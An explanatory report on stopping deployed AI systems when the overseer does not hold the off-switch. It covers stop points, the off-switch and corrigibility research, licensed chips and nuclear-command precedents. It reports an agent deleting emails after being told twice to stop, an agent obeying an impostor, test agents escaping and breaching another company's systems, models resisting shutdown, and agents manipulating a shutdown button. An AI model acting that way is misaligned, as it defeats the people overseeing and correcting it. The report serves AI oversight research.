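# Can human overseers stop an AI deployment when someone else controls the off-switch?

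## What it takes to stop a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people or other software already use, such as a chatbot that answers a company's customers, a program that sorts benefit claims, or an agent that reads mail and acts on it. Stopping it means ending or suspending its operation, either for everyone or only for some uses. An off-switch is any mechanism that does this, whether in software, in hardware or by cutting access. Many of the people whose job is to judge whether a system should run have no off-switch of their own. If a safety team, company board, ombudsman or court concludes that a system must stop, it may have to rely on someone else to stop it.

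An *overseer* is a person or body whose task is to judge whether an AI system should run, with or without the power to stop it. The *principal* is the person or body the system runs for, and whose decision the overseer disputes. The *enforcing subsystem* is the machinery or staff that starts, limits or stops the system, and the *holder of the control* is whoever commands that machinery or staff.

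Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a language model, the file of numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can run. A hospital downloads the file and uses the model on its own servers to summarise patient records. Months later, the developer's safety team finds that the model sometimes leaves drug allergies out of its summaries and orders the model withdrawn. Within the hour, the developer's staff take down the download page and shut down their own service. The hospital's copy keeps summarising records, because the safety team has no access to the hospital's servers and may not know that the hospital has a copy.

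Although the example is invented, the arrangement is common. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that the developer of an open-weight chatbot will generally have no oversight of it once others run it, and that those users can train away the developer's built-in controls. They do not think this makes publication wrong, since the benefits may outweigh the foreseeable misuse. But it does mean that a developer who decides the chatbot should be stopped generally cannot stop the copies other people are running.

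### Four steps, and how each can fail alone

Stopping a deployed AI system requires that someone notice the harm, that someone have the right to order a stop, that the order reach whoever holds the control, and that the enforcing subsystem act. Talk of kill switches covers only the last of these. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, makes the same criticism of all talk of buttons, including the European Union AI Act's demand for a "stop" button on high-risk systems. It argues that stopping is a practice that needs, besides the device, rules about who may press the button and on what evidence.

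Problems are harder to notice when nothing dramatic happens. In one of Perez's scenarios, an ordinary assistant drifts beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a halt on its own. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, likewise argue that the failures that matter most in working systems look like normal operation. Drift can be detected. In an experiment Perez cites, a monitor flagged about 95% of violations, on average nearly four steps before they occurred. But if nobody runs such a monitor, even a company with full authority and a perfect off-switch will let the drifting assistant run.

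Overseers can lack the authority to order a stop even when the danger is obvious and the shutdown mechanism works. An American workplace-safety inspector who finds an imminent danger in a plant cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor must first ask a district court for an order. California addressed a similar lack of authority among refinery workers after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery. Its refinery rules now let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

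People who have the right to stop a machine also don't always use it. In February 2026 an escalator at a subway station near Boston caught a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which any of them was free to press. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. Two incidents prove little about the campaign, but the button was available both times. AI agents add the opposite problem, because someone without the right to stop an agent can pretend to have it. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

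An order to stop an AI system can also fail because the sender does not know who controls the system. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and had the right to end it, but did not know whose agents they were. It therefore had nobody to send a demand to and could only shut the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI, which could have halted the agents at their source, traced the attack to them days later.

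Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, ran an AI agent called OpenClaw on a small computer at home. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest which messages in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. It began deleting messages anyway, and continued after she told it twice, in different words, to stop. She had to run to the computer and end the processes there. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote in an account reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

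Yue noticed the harm, had the right to stop it and gave the order at once, but she gave it to the model. Perez explains that a model only produces text, including requests to delete a message, and a separate program carries out those requests. An instruction to the model is one more input that affects what it produces, but ending that program is an ordinary computer operation that works whatever the model produces. Yue was the overseer, the principal and the holder of the control, which was a short run away. If the computer had been in another company's data centre, she would have needed that company's help.

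Stopping a system can cause damage even when the stop works as intended. A chemical plant keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control while it runs, and an abrupt halt may release them. For this reason, American law provides that even a court-ordered shutdown should proceed "in a safe and orderly manner". The hospital has a milder version of this problem, since staff who have come to rely on the summaries need another way to work through the records before anyone turns the system off. So when an overseer orders a stop, whoever controls the off-switch may have good reason to hesitate, and the order itself may be a mistake.

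### Where a model can be stopped, and by whom

No single halt point stops every part of a running AI agent. Perez counts at least six such points: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors and the power supply. Grouping these by who controls them helps show who can refuse an overseer's request to stop the agent.

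- Weights: whoever has a copy can delete it or decline to load it. Deleting the original does nothing to other copies.
- Servers: shutting down the model's servers ends its answers, but an agent's program on another machine may keep running with commands already issued. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to everyone else, and someone can start the program again elsewhere.
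- User accounts: closing one stops that customer and nobody else.
- Tool credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let an agent into a mailbox or a payment system: revoking one closes that door, though the program may try another.
- Network connections: cutting them isolates the system from the people and services it affects. A model on a machine of its own can still run for whoever is in the room.
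- Chips: their owner can switch them off or assign them to other work. Export controls affect who acquires chips and have no hold on chips already in use. Some researchers have proposed processors that would need a periodically renewed licence key, which would give a manufacturer or regulator a switch it does not have today.

None of these stops reaches backwards. Messages already sent, payments already made and records already altered stay as they are.

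Who controls each site depends on where the model runs. Perez names the typical controller of each site but does not distinguish between hosting arrangements. The division below is therefore an inference from how such services usually work, and a contract can change any entry.

| Place | Developer serves the model | Cloud company serves it | Customer runs it on a closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
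| Weights | Developer | Cloud company has the running copy; developer has the original | Customer has the running copy; developer has the original |
| Servers | Developer, or the firm that rents it machines | Cloud company | Customer or its contractor |
| User accounts | Developer; customer for its own staff | Cloud company; customer for its own staff | Customer |
| Tool credentials | Customer, or the service that issued them | Customer, or the service that issued them | Customer |
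| Network | Developer, and customer at its own end | Cloud company, and customer at its own end | Customer |
| Chips | Owner of the data centre | Cloud company | Customer or its contractor |

A developer that serves its own model can stop it for everyone in an afternoon. If a cloud company serves the model, the developer will often have to ask that company to stop it, or invoke a contract. On a closed network, such as the classified networks on which the Pentagon used Anthropic's model Claude, the developer can do little more than enforce its licence terms and withhold future versions. Revoking the licence makes continued use unlawful or a breach of contract, but it doesn't stop the model from running.

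The table also overstates the control held by overseers who work inside the companies it names. "Developer" in a cell means the people who command the developer's operations staff. A safety researcher or board member at the same firm may, in practice, have as little control over the servers as the safety team had over the hospital.

### Oversight and control

Laws and company policies use the word "oversight" both for watching a system and for being able to stop it, which tends to hide the distance between the two. Manheim and Homewood try to separate these meanings, starting from research on boards of directors, where the same confusion had arisen. That research defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight is watching what others do without doing it oneself. Manheim and Homewood argue that in AI systems, the people and mechanisms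 that run the system exercise control before or during operation. Oversight is either review afterwards or part of policy and governance.

Their main claim, which follows from these definitions, is that oversight meant to prevent a failure always needs control. An alarm that detects anomalies can prevent a failure only if the person it alerts can intervene. If testers who attack a system before its release find a fault, somebody still has to fix it or hold the release back. Oversight without control can still correct a mistake afterwards, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, and it can give managers a reason to take more care next time.

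Almost by definition, someone must have control of an AI system to prevent it from causing harm, but that need not be the overseer. If whoever has control reliably does what the overseer asks, the two can prevent harm as well as a single body that holds both roles. If they disagree, the overseer needs a veto to block the action. Without one, the overseer can only object, and the party in control may ignore the objection.

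In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight more broadly, to include intervention. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and acts. To act, the overseer needs permission, access, skill and willingness, and an intervention must be available at that moment. By this standard, the hospital's distant critic hardly counts as an overseer. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Gaube and colleagues also warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Perez borrows a harsher term for a person in that position, "liability sponge", meaning someone who takes the blame but controls nothing. The narrower sense of oversight, watching and judging, is more useful here because it allows for an overseer who does the job well and still cannot stop the system.

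Courts are a long-standing example of overseers that can issue legally binding orders but depend on another branch of government to enforce them. Alexander Hamilton described this dependence in *The Federalist 78*, a 1788 defense of the plan to appoint federal judges for life under the proposed United States Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse, while the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and depends on the executive even to make its judgments effective.

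Hamilton defended this arrangement because he thought liberty was in danger wherever the power to judge was combined with the power to act. He wanted the two kept separate and judges secure in their posts. The same concern applies to simply giving every overseer an off-switch, because an overseer who can enforce decisions needs oversight too. Hamilton also thought judges could have influence without force, because legislators who expect the courts to obstruct an unjust law will moderate it beforehand. This works only if legislators believe someone will carry out the court's ruling, and an AI company's ethics adviser cannot count on the company believing the same about the adviser's decisions.

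### Four routes to a stop

An overseer who doesn't control the off-switch can still bring about a stop in four ways. This is the report's own working classification, used to compare the cases that follow.

The overseer can persuade whoever controls the off-switch to use it. The developer's safety team calls the hospital and shows it the missing allergies, and the hospital switches the model off. This requires little of anyone, and the decision remains with the hospital.

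Overseers who don't control the off-switch can withdraw something the operation needs, such as labour, expertise, a component, a licence or a signature. If a hospital depends on the developer's engineers to keep a model working and those engineers refuse to do so, the hospital may have to stop using it, though perhaps not for months.

A team that doesn't control the off-switch can still make it harder for a hospital to keep using an AI model. If the team publishes its findings, patients complain, and the hospital's insurer asks questions, the hospital may decide that the model is no longer worth the trouble, even though it would run as well as before.

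The overseer can also turn to someone with power over whoever controls the off-switch: a regulator, a court with officers to enforce its orders, a legislature that controls the budget, or a superior who can dismiss the hospital's director. This works only if that party has the necessary power and is willing to use it, so the overseer has one more party to convince.

One act may take several of these routes at once. An engineer who resigns withdraws her labour, and if she publicly explains why, she also gives the holder more reason to stop the system. The holder usually responds to a withdrawal by *substitution*, replacing the person or supplier who refuses with one who does not. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to find a replacement and whether the operation can run in the meantime.

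## Shutdown designs and who holds the switch

Research on shutting down AI systems has mostly asked whether the machine will resist. A machine pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it once someone turns it off, so a capable enough machine has a reason to disable its off-switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), found that some frontier models resisted shutdown in tests.

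Most proposed remedies change the machine's goals, or the way it learns, so that this reason disappears. They also rely on assumptions, usually made in passing, about who presses the button, and these matter a good deal to an overseer who cannot reach the button.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action on behalf of a human. The action is worth some amount U to her, which she knows but the robot does not. The robot can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to maximize her payoff.

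If she chooses rationally, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, waiting is never worse than either alternative.

As an invented example, suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −20.

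- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Waiting for her decision: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot gains 6 by leaving her in control of the switch, entirely because it is uncertain about U. A robot certain that U was +10 would get 10 whether it acted or waited, because it would have nothing to learn from her.

People also make mistakes. If she chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 14e, which beats switching off as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time. If the robot instead sees a 0.9 chance that the action is good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot does better to bypass her once her error rate passes 18%. If it were certain the action was good, it would do better to bypass her at any error rate above zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a human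 whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is not much use to them. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human's choice. If it had another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

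The result depends on the press giving the robot information about U. If the human pressed at random half the time, waiting would be worth −1 in the first example, so the robot should switch itself off instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random press to a lightning strike.

### One person objects, another holds the switch

In the game, the same human knows what the action is worth, is helped or harmed by it, and holds the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list a second human among the complications they leave to future work. The version below divides these roles between two people and is this report's illustration, not a published result.

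The overseer knows whether the action is good or bad, and U is still her payoff, but she can only object because someone else holds the switch. He gains 5 whenever the action goes ahead, good or bad, perhaps because he earns a fee or meets a deadline. He also gives the overseer's payoff a weight w, ignoring it at w = 0 and counting it as fully as his own gain at w = 1. Letting the action run is thus worth 5 + wU to him, and stopping it is worth 0.

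| Weight w | Action is good (U = +10) | Action is bad (U = −20) | He cannot tell which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −5 | 4 |

If the action is bad and the holder believes the overseer's objection, he stops only if 5 − 20w is below 0, so w must be greater than 0.25. A holder with w = 0.2 can fully believe her report and still carry on, because he comes out 1 ahead. Better evidence won't change his decision, since he already believes her.

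At w = 0.5 he would stop a bad action if he knew it was bad. But an overseer might object to good and bad actions alike, perhaps because she takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for successes. He would then learn nothing from her objection, so he would fall back on the original odds and expect 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 from going ahead. He would ignore her even when she was right. He would give way to her only if w were above 2.5.

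The overseer doesn't have to judge every action correctly. If she objects to every bad action and to fewer than a third of the good ones, a holder with w = 0.5 will still stop the AI whenever she objects. In practice an overseer and a holder deal with each other repeatedly, so she could build credibility by objecting sparingly, or lose it by objecting too often.

An added cost greater than 1, such as a fine or a lost customer, would stop the holder with w = 0.2 from taking an action he believes is bad. A good action is worth 7 to him, so a cost below 7 would not deter him from it. If he doesn't believe the objection, the cost has to exceed 4.6 to stop him. Withdrawing something he needs can also stop an action he believes is bad, by cutting his gain from 5 to below 4, provided he can't find a replacement.

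Dividing the roles of overseer and switch holder also changes what the robot should do. A robot that serves the overseer gains nothing by waiting for a holder who never presses the button. Waiting is worth −2 to it, the same as acting, so it would do better to switch itself off. A robot that serves the holder has no reason to interfere with the switch, but the bad action still goes ahead because the holder doesn't press it. A robot can therefore be willing to stop when the switch is pressed and still not help an overseer who wants it stopped.

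### Who presses the button in other designs

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. A corrigible system lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them. It repairs or reports broken safety measures, and any new agents it builds are also corrigible.

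Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers give the agent one reward for doing its job and another for shutting down when they press the button. The second reward is hard to set. Suppose the job is worth 10 to the agent and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press. By tricking them, the agent can cut that chance to 10%, but doing so reduces its reward by 1. If shutting down is worth 4, the agent averages 7 by behaving honestly and 8.4 by using the trick. If shutting down is worth 16, the agent gains by tricking them into pressing more often. At exactly 10, neither trick raises its average reward. These numbers are invented, but Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, too low a shutdown reward gives the agent a reason to prevent the press and too high a reward gives it a reason to cause one.

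The obvious fix is utility indifference, which keeps adjusting the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same reward whether or not the button is pressed. The agent does then shut down when the programmers press the button. But an agent writing software for construction machinery would not accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines obey the button, because it is indifferent to shutdown. An agent may also arrange for its own button to be pressed. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It values watching the coin at 5 and building a small arm that presses the button on tails at 10, because it evaluates its actions as though the button will stay unpressed, and with the arm in place an unpressed button means heads. Soares and colleagues list five requirements for a solution and know of none that meets them all.

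The corrigibility proposal starts from the possibility that programmers have specified the agent's goals badly, but it assumes that those same programmers should decide when to press the shutdown button. An agent that is corrigible toward its developer would be no use to a safety researcher whom the developer has overruled, because if the developer doesn't press the button, the agent receives no correction. A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), has the same gap. It would give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, and it treats the words "shut down" as showing what the person who says them prefers. If two people gave opposite instructions, the agent would need a further rule about whose to follow.

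*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) deals with machines that learn by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside to keep it dry. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to stay indoors, which the human did not intend.

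"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes overriding the robot's behaviour directly and having it learn as though it will never be interrupted again. The standard method Q-learning already works this way, because it values each move by the best move available afterwards, whether or not the robot goes on to make it. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change because it learns from the moves the robot actually makes, including those people force on it. The mathematical guarantee requires some presses of the stop button to have no effect while the robot is learning, because constant interruption would keep it from exploring. The chance that a press works rises towards certainty over time.

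Orseau and Armstrong assume that the human has given the robot the right reward for its task. They also restrict interruption to the ways the designers have specified, such as a digitally signed message, so that not just anyone can stop the robot. Requiring a signature would have blocked the stranger in Perez's account who posed as an agent's owner, but it would also block any overseer to whom the designers had not given one.

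Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets three requirements for an agent: it should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which satisfy some seemingly innocuous conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. An earlier abstract of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will accept greater losses to do this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether arguments of this kind support fears of a catastrophe, and points out that some of the remedies have serious drawbacks of their own. Thornley's three requirements do not specify who presses the button. An agent that met them all would shut down for a careful inspector or for a thief, and would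 keep running if neither could reach the button.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, is more sceptical of the person holding the switch. He writes that designs that let humans turn an AI off depend on those humans judging well whether it should be off and then acting on their judgment. He warns that people may have trouble assessing the AI and may be tempted to keep enjoying its benefits. In the illustration above, the holder's gain of 5 represents this temptation.

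His proposal, which builds on *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024), is to give the AI the first goal of shutting itself down. Useful work is its second goal, which it pursues because it can't reach its off-switch. Two software enclosures surround the AI, one inside the other, with the switch between them. The designers deliberately make the inner enclosure weak enough that any ability that would worry them also lets the AI get out and reach the switch. For instance, if they fear that the AI might gain free access to the web, they can set up a web page that lets it out, or shuts it down, as soon as it visits. An AI that has become dangerously capable should then switch itself off before it does anything else.

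Soares and colleagues had already noted that an agent that badly wants to shut down but cannot press its own button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. Giving the AI an easy way to shut itself down reduces that danger only if it finds this option before it finds a way to do harm. Conitzer adds that an AI might work well for years, long enough for people to depend on it, and then discover how to shut itself down.

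Nobody has to press the button in this design, but people still decide what happens next. Conitzer offers an informal proof that developers following it would never create a dangerous AI, and the proof needs four assumptions:

- every dangerous ability has a lesser version that is enough to escape the inner enclosure;
- developers test a system with that lesser ability before they build anything stronger;
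- the system does escape, and presses the button at once;
- the developers then stop creating stronger AI.

He especially doubts the last one. Although the AI would control its off-switch, its developers could restart it behind a stronger inner enclosure each time it shut itself down, perhaps in competition with one another.

### Protection systems built apart from the controls

The designs so far depend on how the machine reasons or learns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to put shutdown mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning, with responses ranging from slowing the agent down to ending it. Under this advice, the organisations that deploy an agent would decide when to intervene, and whoever controls the machines and software it runs on would also have to reverse its effects where necessary, since halting it may not be enough.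 These duties are sensible, but they fall on parties that already have control of the agent.

Refineries and chemical plants have long kept the means of stopping a process separate from the means of running it. The international standard for this practice is IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems. In a reactor that must not exceed a certain pressure, for example, the ordinary control system reads a sensor and continually adjusts valves to keep the pressure near its target. A second system, with its own sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve, closes the feed only if the pressure passes a fixed limit. The standard calls for enough separation that a fault in the control system, such as a stuck sensor, cannot disable the second system.

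The separation helps when people disagree as well as when parts fail. Engineers choose the limit and the order of the shutdown steps in advance, when no production run is at stake. The system then shuts down automatically at that limit, so nobody has to persuade a shift manager to give up a night's output.

But the plant's owner usually owns both systems. Staff sometimes need to bypass the protection to test or repair it, and the standard requires controls on bypasses because a temporary one can easily become permanent. An owner determined to keep the plant running can also order a bypass. The arrangement gives an overseer outside the company a way to force a stop only if she has a say over the limit and over who may bypass it.

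An AI agent could have a similar guard. In the OpenClaw case, a separate program could have held the password to Yue's mailbox and cut the agent off after, say, its third deletion without her approval, regardless of how the model responded to her messages. Such a guard needs something to measure and a meaningful limit. Deletions and payments can be counted and capped. But when an assistant drifts from its task through a series of reasonable steps, there is no equivalent of reactor pressure to measure, and so nothing to trigger the guard.

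### Chips that need a renewed licence

Owners generally control their industrial protection systems, but a licence for computer chips could, at least in principle, let someone other than the owner stop the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the basic scheme, called offline licensing. Each licence is a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has done that amount, it shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another licence. Offline licensing could be used to make exported chips less worth stealing or smuggling.

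*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed doing this in firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, with a regulator issuing the licences. Petrie thought existing chips could potentially support it within a year if they had certain common security features, which Nvidia's H100 appeared to have. A skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might find one weak point in the firmware and defeat the lock, so *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building it into the chip's circuits instead.

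The newer design scatters thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls a simple operation the chip needs, such as part of addition or data routing. Its allowance of operations starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number with a private key and returns the result as a licence. The block checks the signature, raises its allowance, then counts down with each operation and stops working at zero. Old licences can't be reused because each request carries a different number.

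Ten thousand of these blocks would take up about 0.5% of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Another design puts enforcement in one heavily protected processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this design as easier to harden physically but also a single point of failure.

Petrie chose expiring licences because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. The operator would also have to keep asking for new licences, so an overseer who holds the key could stop the system by not replying, whereas a system with an ordinary off-switch runs until someone acts.

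Petrie leaves the choice of who would hold the key outside the scope of his paper, though he suggests domestic regulators or countries that have joined an international agreement. None of the likely candidates is neutral. A regulator would need statutory authority, and it answers to a government that may be running the system in dispute. A chip manufacturer could hold the key, but its revenue comes from customers who need their chips to work. An AI company could give the key to its own safety team, but could take it back if the team refused to sign. In each case, the earlier question about the holder's weight w also applies to the holder of the key.

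Petrie suggests sharing the key by requiring several independent parties to sign a licence, much as some missile launches require two officers with separate keys. The number of signatures required determines who has a veto. If all five of five parties must sign, any one of them can stop the chips, whether that is a dissenting overseer or the least reasonable member of the group, and so can an accident that destroys one party's key. If only three of the five must sign, an overseer who objects can stop the chips only if two others also refuse.

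A thief who copied the private key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy could disable the chips permanently. Petrie therefore recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips. He also recommends licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection does not halt legitimate work. However, this means that refusing a new licence may take days to stop a chip, which makes licences a poor tool for emergencies.

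The lock also acts on whole chips, so an authoriser who wanted to stop one model could stop everything else running on them, including a hospital's record summaries. Petrie thinks later versions might license particular model weights or approved tasks, but his main design doesn't do this. The design needs the leading chip designers to cooperate, and a flaw in the blocks could lock out people entitled to use their chips. Outsiders would have to trust the way the manufacturer installed the keys. Operators of closed networks might object to sending out even the roughly 10 kilobytes that each request requires. New chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones, which would keep running without a licence.

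The hardest objection is that whoever holds a key that can stop dangerous computing can also stop any other computing, and could use that power to punish a rival or extract a concession. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how dangerous the systems are. In the first example, where actions had a 0.4 chance of being bad, letting everything run was worth −2 to the people affected, so even a key holder who refused every request would leave them better off, at 0. If each action instead has a 0.9 chance of being good, letting everything run is worth 7, and the same key holder would reduce that to 0.

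## Nuclear weapons: a petition, a promise of consultation and a second key

Since 1945 the President of the United States has had the final say over the use of American nuclear weapons, and others have tried to restrain him. The scientists who helped build the first bomb could only ask him to hold back. Britain, which has hosted American bombers since 1948, had a promise that the two governments would decide together. From 1958 to 1963 it also had launch keys for 60 missiles that carried American warheads.

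### The scientists who asked

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build an atomic bomb, because he wanted to deter Hitler from using one. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, he asked to go home, and he left before Christmas. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. American officials nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary of a later interview. He first explained them publicly four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). The project could easily do without one physicist, and because he kept quiet, his resignation could not be a protest or encourage anyone to follow him.

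Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago stayed and tried persuasion. A committee of seven, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a report for the government on 11 June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics. Lasting safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust it required. The committee proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

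Franck and colleagues also argued that even people who thought an agreement hopeless should want to delay the first explosion, because it would start an arms race and the United States could first build up its stockpile. They guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.

Franck took the report to Washington the next day to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. One of Stimson's aides told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, so Franck left it with an assistant. According to the Nuclear Museum, Arthur Compton, the physicist in charge of the Chicago work, attached a cover note objecting that the committee had ignored the lives the bomb would probably save, and that without its use the world would have no adequate warning. An army censor later inked out one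 sentence of the report and changed others. The committee had called the bomb a million times more destructive than a rocket, and the censor changed this to a thousand times.

The government had its own panel of scientific advisers: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton himself. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the panel disagreed with Franck's committee and concluded that no technical test would convince Japan to surrender. Stimson and his advisers also found the committee's case unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). Franck never got his meeting, but the president's advisers did consider a demonstration and rejected it.

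Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then tried to reach the president directly. His first draft, dated 3 July, asked President Truman to rule out atomic bombs altogether in the present phase of the war. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), was dated 17 July, the day after the first test explosion, and asked for less. Szilard and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. The signers included Eugene Wigner, one of the leading physicists of the day, and the laboratory's director of biology, but also junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Their opening paragraph acknowledged that the Army had the bombs and that Truman would decide whether to use them.

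Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Groves disliked Szilard and kept the petition until August. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman ever saw it. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later.

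The signers had few other ways to apply pressure. Secrecy law barred them from telling the public, and a strike would have come too late, since the Chicago laboratory had finished its main contribution and Los Alamos was assembling the bombs. Signing may also have been risky. Two lists in the same archive file sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often note when each left the project. Gene Dannen, who published a transcription of the petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate.

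The petition might have changed nothing even if Groves had passed it on promptly. On 26 July the Allies published surrender terms in the Potsdam Declaration, and Japan did not accept them. The declaration did not mention the atomic bomb, and the signers could have complained that its terms were too vague. But Truman could still have agreed with the petition and decided that Japan's response had met its main condition.

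### Britain's promise of a joint decision

The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave Britain more than a promise of consultation, because it required the United States to get British consent before using an atomic weapon. Members of Congress were disturbed when they learned of this, and American negotiators got the provision removed in January 1948.

British Prime Minister Clement Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950, during the Korean War, after press reports suggested that President Truman was considering using the bomb in China. American officials advised Truman not to make any commitment that would restrict the United States. In his *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, the diplomat Philip Jessup recorded that Truman nevertheless said he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, Truman refused,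 saying that writing down a man's word made it no better.

The next day, Truman's officials drafted a public statement that promised only to keep Britain informed, and Attlee accepted it. They later asked the British to delete Truman's original remark from their minutes, saying he had corrected it. The British removed the remark from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

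Britain got a firmer promise about the bases on its territory. Attlee and Truman reached an understanding in 1951, and Winston Churchill and Truman confirmed it in a communiqué of January 1952 (Truman Library). Using the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". The prime minister later told Parliament that the understanding covered more than nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960).

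The communiqué does not cover what happens if the governments disagree. A British minister could read "joint decision" as giving Britain a veto. An American president could reply that the circumstances had left no time to agree. Americans flew the aircraft and controlled the bombs, and Britain had no device that would keep a bomber on the ground, so a British objection would work only if American commanders chose to respect it.

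In April 1986 President Reagan wanted to include F-111 aircraft based in England in a bombing raid on Libya, which he held responsible for an attack on a Berlin nightclub. He asked Margaret Thatcher for permission, and she gave it after questioning the targets and the legal basis. France and Spain refused to let the aircraft cross their territory, so the crews flew a much longer route around them. The raid showed that Washington would ask, but not what it would do if Thatcher refused, because she agreed.

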